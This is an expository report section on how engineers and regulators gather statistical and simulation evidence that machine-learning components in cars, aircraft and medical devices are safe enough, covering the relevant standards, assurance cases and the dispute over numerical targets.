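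Engineers have to search combinations of conditions to find failures that nobody has recorded. Agrell and colleagues at DNV give the example of the Mercedes A-Class, which a Swedish magazine flipped during a sudden swerve in 1997. In a simple model, a car skids when v²/r exceeds μg and tips when v²/r exceeds gb/h, where v is the car's speed, r the radius of the turn, μ the tyres' coefficient of friction, g the acceleration due to gravity, b half the distance between the left and right wheels, and h the height of the car's centre of mass. The car therefore tips before it skids if b/h is less than μ. Agrell and colleagues argue that the manufacturer could have calculated the lowest tipping speed before building a car.

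One adaptive search steers simulations towards the conditions where the probability of failure is 1%. This saves effort because tests deep inside the safe or the dangerous region add little information. One example of adaptive testing starts with five tests and uses the uncertainty of a Gaussian process to choose ten more, one by one. Varying one condition at a time over the same number of tests missed most of the shape of the response.

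The method is better at finding dangerous combinations than at certifying that they are rare. A 1% boundary is still far from the limits in IEC 61508. A vehicle that fails 1% of the time under certain conditions would stay within SIL 3 only if it met those conditions no more than once in 100,000 hours. Lowering the boundary to one in ten million would not solve the problem, because the result would depend on the assumed shape of the tail. In a normal distribution, 1% lies 2.3 standard deviations from the mean and one in ten million lies 5.2, where there may be no data to check the assumption.

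### Encounters in the air

Aviation offers the most mature example of evidence from simulation. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and recommend a climb or descent. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored it as the successor to TCAS, which airliners have carried for decades. Its designers modeled each encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large loss for a near collision and small losses for alerts and reversals, and used dynamic programming to compute the best advice. The result is a table rather than a trained network, but a learned component would need the same form of safety argument.

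Near collisions are too rare to study in flight. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore used radar recordings to build statistical models of how aircraft move when they come close to one another. They could then generate very large numbers of realistic encounters and compare the share that ended in a near collision with and without the system. The calculation splits the rate in two:

near collisions per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a near collision in an encounter

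Radar data give the rate of dangerous encounters, so simulation only has to estimate how often an encounter leads to a near collision. Suppose dangerous encounters happen once in 10,000 flight hours. A target of one near collision in ten million hours then allows one near collision per 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, about 3,000 simulated encounters without a near collision would support that target, instead of 30 million hours of flying.

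The method assumes that future encounters will resemble the recorded ones, but new kinds of aircraft or new traffic rules could change them. It also assumes that pilots respond as the model predicts. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller's instruction that contradicted it. Designers can simulate pilots who don't follow TCAS, but they have to assume how common such pilots are.

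Roads are a harder case than encounters between two aircraft, where a few numbers, such as position, speed and rate of climb, are enough to describe each aircraft. A street contains parked cars, children and reflections, and a learned component may fail because of how one of them looks. A traffic model that gets every movement right could still miss such a failure.

### Counting the evidence from before the test

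The rule of three assumes that nobody knows anything about a car before its first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a safety engineers' mailing list by a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, calls this unrealistic because nobody would build such a vehicle without taking many precautions first. It is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had.

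A full Bayesian answer needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which no engineer can defend in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In a simple version, an assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some good value ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one least favourable to the claim. To claim that the rate is no higher than H, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above H. After n miles without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

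θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nH))

Let H be the rate of deaths from human driving, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and let ε be a tenth of H. The table shows how far the fleet must drive without a death for 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than H.

| Confidence before driving that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
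| 90% | 76 million |

Good prior evidence therefore greatly reduces the driving needed, but the assessor has to justify the 90%. The method is conservative about everything except that number. If the 90% comes from simulation, the prior doesn't account for dangers missing from the simulator, and 76 million uneventful miles may not be enough to reveal them.

### What a software update does to old evidence

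All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. The 2025 message calls this assumption "invariance of everything" and defends it as a useful best case, because a claim that fails even under perfect conditions is certainly too optimistic. In practice, developers change their software constantly, and strictly speaking, each change creates a new system with no record of its own.

Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. If it released new software every month and counted only the miles since the last release, each version would have about 17 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 17 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. Driving the 275 million miles needed to lower that bound to the human rate would take well over a year without changing the software, and leaving known faults unfixed for that long would endanger people.

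Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It points out that safety researchers routinely group versions of a technology together, and that recent miles make up a growing share of its total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the next release, because one bad update could reach every car before the pooled crash rate changed. Waymo says it evaluates each release separately before deployment and does not treat the crash comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough.

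Old evidence still counts if a developer can show that an update has not made the system less safe. An engineer can sometimes argue that a change to conventional software affects only one function, but retraining a neural network can change every weight, so its behaviour may shift on any input, including ones it used to handle well. The developer can run the new version on recorded situations that the old one handled safely. If it handles 10,000 of them without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate in situations of that kind, provided the developer did not train it on those recordings.

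## What safety standards and regulators ask of learned components

A developer still has to convince someone else that the evidence gathered about a system is sufficient. Standards, guidance and laws could apply research on uncertainty and risk by requiring a learned component to report its uncertainty, requiring someone to check that estimate, or requiring decisions to follow a particular risk measure. Unlike the rules for banks, the main documents prescribe no risk measure, and only European aviation guidance comes close to calling for an uncertainty estimate while the system is running. Nearly all of them call for evidence of good performance, but they usually leave the developer to propose how good it has to be.

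### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as with the classifier at Tempe. Under the standard, developers should decide how much risk may remain, set a validation target to show that the vehicle stays within that limit, and look for conditions that trigger failures. The standard has no general requirement that components report their uncertainty.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 (which covers malfunctions) to AI. ISO says it was "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument.

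ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". But in the final draft, ISO put "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification" in an informative annex, so a developer can conform without following it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the binding requirements. Developers must justify their safety requirements, set pass or fail criteria for every component test, and report any conditions in which the system falls short. The listed requirements don't include reporting a component's uncertainty. But if a developer relies on a confidence score to meet a safety requirement, the duty to verify that requirement should also cover the score.

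UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case (another name for an assurance case) and safety performance indicators. An indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If a developer claims that its cars miss fewer than one stop sign in 1,000 and the fleet misses more, the claim is false and the developer has to find out why. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the vehicle as a whole. A developer that relies on a confidence score has to defend that reliance in the safety case, as it would any other claim.

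Language models raise problems that these documents barely cover. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the hazard of delayed steering in a vehicle that uses a language model, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. Better calibration does not remove this hazard, because even a well-calibrated probability can arrive after the car needed to turn.

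### Safety functions in any industry

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers safety functions in general, such as stopping a machine when a person comes near. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged under the title *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

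The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, and Class II can do so with additional methods. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods was known when the report came out, so a Class III model is hard to justify unless engineers isolate it so well that it cannot affect a safety function. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, although engineers can review the code libraries that run them as they would any other software.

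TR 5469 gives non-binding advice on uncertainty estimates. It describes a network's confidence as useful but warns that it "requires careful calibration to a probability and is subject to risks", because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

The report also acknowledges that testing cannot give a "hard upper bound for error rate", but it can give a confidence interval if the test data resemble the data in use. For rare but severe events, the report suggests choosing test cases in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. At the crossing, mistaking a person for a shadow adds a loss of 980 compared with stopping, and mistaking a shadow for a person adds 20. Multiplying these losses by the 3% probability of a person and the 97% probability of a shadow gives 29.4 and 19.4, so about 60% of the test shapes should be people. A component that missed 5% of people and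 made no other errors would then be wrong in 3% of tests but only 0.15% of encounters on the road. The tester still has to decide how severe each error is.

ISO/IEC is preparing a successor, TS 22440, that will contain requirements. BSI, Britain's standards body, says the project is needed because existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will provide examples.

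### Aircraft and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking that learned components report their uncertainty. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says that applicants should design systems to monitor whether their inputs are within the intended operating conditions and whether their outputs reach a specified level of confidence. Applicants should also provide quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than in training. Such limits usually assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so they offer little assurance in unfamiliar conditions. The concept paper is guidance, and EASA has since proposed formal specifications and acceptable ways of meeting them.

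The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are developing a joint standard for machine learning, and *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the seventh draft. The draft covers only models trained on labelled examples that do not learn further in use. It also excludes functions whose failure would be worse than "major" on aviation's severity scale, including any whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The committee takes a performance-based approach because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The thresholds come from the requirements for each aircraft system, so the standard does not set a general error rate.

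The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance with confidence intervals and separately for relevant groups of patients. These intervals describe uncertainty about the device's average performance. If a device detects 380 of 400 tumours, its detection rate is 95%, with a confidence interval of about 92–97%. A doctor cannot tell from that interval how uncertain the device's result is for a particular scan.

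The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future software changes, the tests for them and the results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Setting numerical criteria in advance prevents the manufacturer from adjusting them to suit the results, but the tests may still miss a new kind of failure.

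Much of this material is still in draft or due for revision.

| Document | Edition or most recent stage |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024; ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and lists two preliminary successor projects as abandoned |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 |
| TR 5469 | First edition, January 2024 |
| TS 22440 | Committee draft; comments on Part 3 closed in April 2026 |
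| EASA guidance | Second concept paper, 2024; rule proposal, November 2025 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for June 2026; EUROCAE plans supporting information for June 2027 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025; separate final guidance on planned changes, December 2024 |

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. They can achieve robustness partly through backup or fail-safe plans.

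Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A provider therefore cannot choose a flattering threshold after seeing the results. The Act does not specify what the threshold should be, or require a system to attach an uncertainty estimate to each output. A detector that labels every shape at the crossing a shadow could have a declared accuracy of 97% if 97% of the shapes are shadows.

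An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as safety components in traffic management or water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. EASA's proposal is part of that work.

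Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, point out that the Act and ISO/PAS 8800 also define AI differently. The standard limits the term to models that reach results "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They read the Act as covering any sufficiently complex system of rules, although its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. A developer may therefore have to decide separately for each document whether its software counts as AI.

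### An assurance case for stop signs

An assurance case links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions behind that link. Hawkins works through an example for a stop-sign detector in a self-driving vehicle on UK roads.

The example starts from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The designers combine this limit with assumptions about speed, braking and the camera's frame rate to require that the detector find stop signs in 95% of the video frames that have one within 80 metres. They then translate this and two other requirements into a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 across the expected range of weather and lighting. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and how well the detector locates each sign. The table shows the part of the case that concerns fog.

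| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector achieves a mAP of at least 0.90 in the expected range of fog |
| Evidence | With artificial haze added to the test images, the chosen model keeps the required score up to a haze level of 0.5 |
| Assumptions | Artificial haze affects the detector as real fog does; the training images, from German roads and a different camera, are similar enough to what the vehicle will see; a mAP of 0.90 is enough to meet the original requirements |
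| Remaining doubt | How the detector performs in denser fog, and whether its errors tend to fall on the same signs |

If the vehicle may meet fog denser than a haze level of 0.5, the evidence does not cover the whole claim. Hawkins suggests that designers could respond by permitting driving only up to a certain level of fog. The vehicle would then need a reliable way to measure fog, and the safety case would need evidence that this measurement works.

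Assumptions need support as well. In one example, ISO's draft attaches separate arguments to assumptions, inferences and evidence at "assurance claim points". To support the assumption about haze, a developer could photograph the same signs in clear weather and in real fog, add haze to the clear images, and compare the detector's scores on the hazy and foggy images.

A more serious concern is that a detector could meet the 95% requirement for frames and still miss too many stop signs. Suppose the vehicle passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss only one. If the missed frames are scattered at random, the vehicle will almost never miss a sign, because it sees each one many times as it approaches. But if the missed frames all belong to the same signs, perhaps those partly hidden by branches, the vehicle could miss 5% of signs completely. That is ten signs per 1,000 miles, or ten times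 the limit. Counting missed signs instead of missed frames would distinguish the two cases.

The 80-metre distance also depends on assumptions about speed and braking. At 50 mph, braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared takes about 83 metres, so 80 metres is enough only if the vehicle approaches more slowly or brakes harder.

The example does not require the detector to report its confidence, even though the vehicle combines results from many frames to decide whether a sign is there. If the designers wanted to weight each frame by the detector's confidence, they would need to add a claim that the confidence scores are calibrated and test it in fog as well as in clear weather.

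A good detector is only part of a safe system. DNV's *AssuranceOps* gives the example of a claim that a ship can navigate safely in fog, which depends on the vision model handling reduced visibility and on the navigation system remaining robust in the same conditions.

### How DNV grades the knowledge behind a probability

DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (September 2023, the current edition), covers assurance in any industry. Hafver (2025) explains in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* that the practice sets requirements for the assurance process. That process then produces the requirements for the AI component and the evidence. The assurance team describes the system and the interests of everyone it affects, plans how to support each claim, gathers the evidence and judges whether confidence is justified.

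Uncertainty has a larger role in DNV's practice than in most of the other documents. According to *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, Operations Engineer's summary, the practice gives guidance on building a probabilistic model of how uncertainty about components affects claims about the whole system. It also discusses the strength of the knowledge behind those claims. Hafver defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which does not require developers to use the average, CVaR or any other particular formula.

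The strength of knowledge matters because the 3% at the crossing might come from thousands of checked images or from an engineer's guess. *Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025), a paper from DNV's research department, proposes grading knowledge by how objective it is. An assessor considers how people produced the evidence, how they reasoned from it, and whether experts with different backgrounds agree.

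To assess the 3% figure, the assessor would ask whether the images were a fair sample with reliable labels, and whether the people interpreting them were independent of the developer. Experts on sensors and on pedestrian behaviour would also need to agree that the shape ahead resembles those in the sample. Haugen wants experts to judge the evidence as a whole and rejects adding up points on a checklist. A total could hide a fatal weakness. For example, if the images came from the wrong city, having independent people interpret them would not make up for it.

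The drawback of grading knowledge as strong or weak is that two experts may grade the same evidence differently, and a vehicle cannot use "weak knowledge" in a loss calculation. A credal set, meaning a set of probabilities consistent with the evidence, is one way to connect the grade to the calculation. If strong knowledge supports a probability range of 2–4%, a vehicle that minimises average loss should slow down throughout that range. If weak knowledge supports only a range of 0–20%, proceeding, slowing and stopping are each best for some probability in the range. The grade then indicates whether the evidence settles the decision or the developer needs more.

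Haugen also treats rejecting a true claim as a risk, because keeping a safe system out of use can cause harm. Demanding ever stronger evidence is therefore not always cautious.

In March 2026, DNV (2026) announced *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper that builds on this approach. It calls for continuous assurance of systems that change, because a one-time assessment is not enough for them. It says developers should model the whole system, including its users and surroundings, break the risk into manageable parts, link claims to evidence, and update the argument as conditions change. In 2018, Agrell and colleagues at DNV had argued for putting a risk measure into the objective that a model optimises, whereas the principles in the 2026 announcement concern the argument built around the model. DNV has a commercial interest in continuous assurance, though frequent software updates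 are a good reason for it.

The *AssuranceOps* approach would revisit the assurance case whenever developers retrain a model or detect a problem, and would limit new work to the affected modules. This could save a lot of effort when a change affects one sensor, but less when developers retrain a whole network.

DNV's *Building Confidence in Model-Based Predictions* recommends separating randomness from gaps in knowledge when quantifying uncertainty. However, common methods often failed to separate the two in experiments by de Jong and colleagues.

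### The dispute over numerical targets

Engineers disagree about whether a learned component should have to meet a numerical target, such as a maximum share of missed stop signs. Those in favour argue that without a target, a developer can stop testing as soon as the results look good, and a regulator has no agreed basis for refusing approval. TR 5469 uses numerical targets for core functions that nobody can prove correct. Developers derive "acceptable failure rate targets" from goals for the whole system, then use those targets and a confidence level to decide how large the test must be.

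Critics object that this derivation is often missing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. This has not been done for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and require the driver to take over in others. Nolte and colleagues find that ISO requires traceable links between vehicle safety and component safety but gives no specific method for establishing them. In the stop-sign example, for instance, the same 95% could mean almost no missed signs or ten times too many.

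Supporters of targets can reply that this is a reason to choose better numbers, such as a limit on missed signs instead of missed frames. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* itself proposes statistical methods and finds that most apply equally to learned and conventional software. It criticizes the missing step between the vehicle and the component, not the use of numbers.

A deeper objection to treating software failures as random is that they are systematic. Safety engineers use this term for a failure that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change, for example to the design, can eliminate. A network that misses a certain image will normally miss it every time, so the measured failure rate depends on how often such images appear in the test. If the network fails on images with leafy branches, and these are rarer in the test than on the road, the measured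 rate will be too low, however many images the developer uses.

IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures in conventional software mainly by requiring stricter development methods for more dangerous functions. Opponents of numerical targets want a similar approach for learned components. Developers would control the quality of the data and training, restrict where the system may operate, and add an independent safeguard. When nobody can justify a target for a particular measure, such as the number of label checks, developers could apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle.

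A developer could follow every step a standard prescribes and still produce a detector that misses one sign in ten, and only measurement would reveal it. Engineers can review conventional code by tracing each requirement to the lines that implement it. SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that the internal design of a learned model cannot be traced to its intended function in this way, so review provides less assurance. Haugen adds that people often accept compliance with a standard as sufficient proof because a good standard reflects established practice. For AI, there may be no adequate practice for a standard to reflect.

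Nolte and colleagues weaken the case for treating AI as entirely different from conventional software. Much of the uncertainty comes from the open world in which a vehicle drives, so an unforeseen situation can make hand-written software fail too. Learned components add other problems, such as slight changes in input that cause large changes in output. But if unfamiliar situations make it impossible to justify a failure rate for learned components, the same is true for conventional perception software.

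Limiting where a learned component is used can reduce the reliability that its developer has to demonstrate. Aviation regulators tolerate a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that limit takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, compared with the 3 billion needed to demonstrate the limit for catastrophic failures. Keeping machine learning out of the most critical functions therefore replaces an untestable claim with one that a large fleet could test. Regulators apply these rates to failures of aircraft functions, not to software, so the developer still has to follow a suitable development process.

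A developer who adds an independent safeguard can also set a less demanding target for the learned component, but must measure the safeguard's failure rate.

Test results are better grounds for rejecting a component than for accepting one. A detector that misses 30 of 1,000 stop signs in a representative test fails a 0.5% limit on its miss rate, however well its development process is documented. If it misses none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its miss rate at 95% confidence, which is within the limit, but the bound applies only to signs like those in the test.
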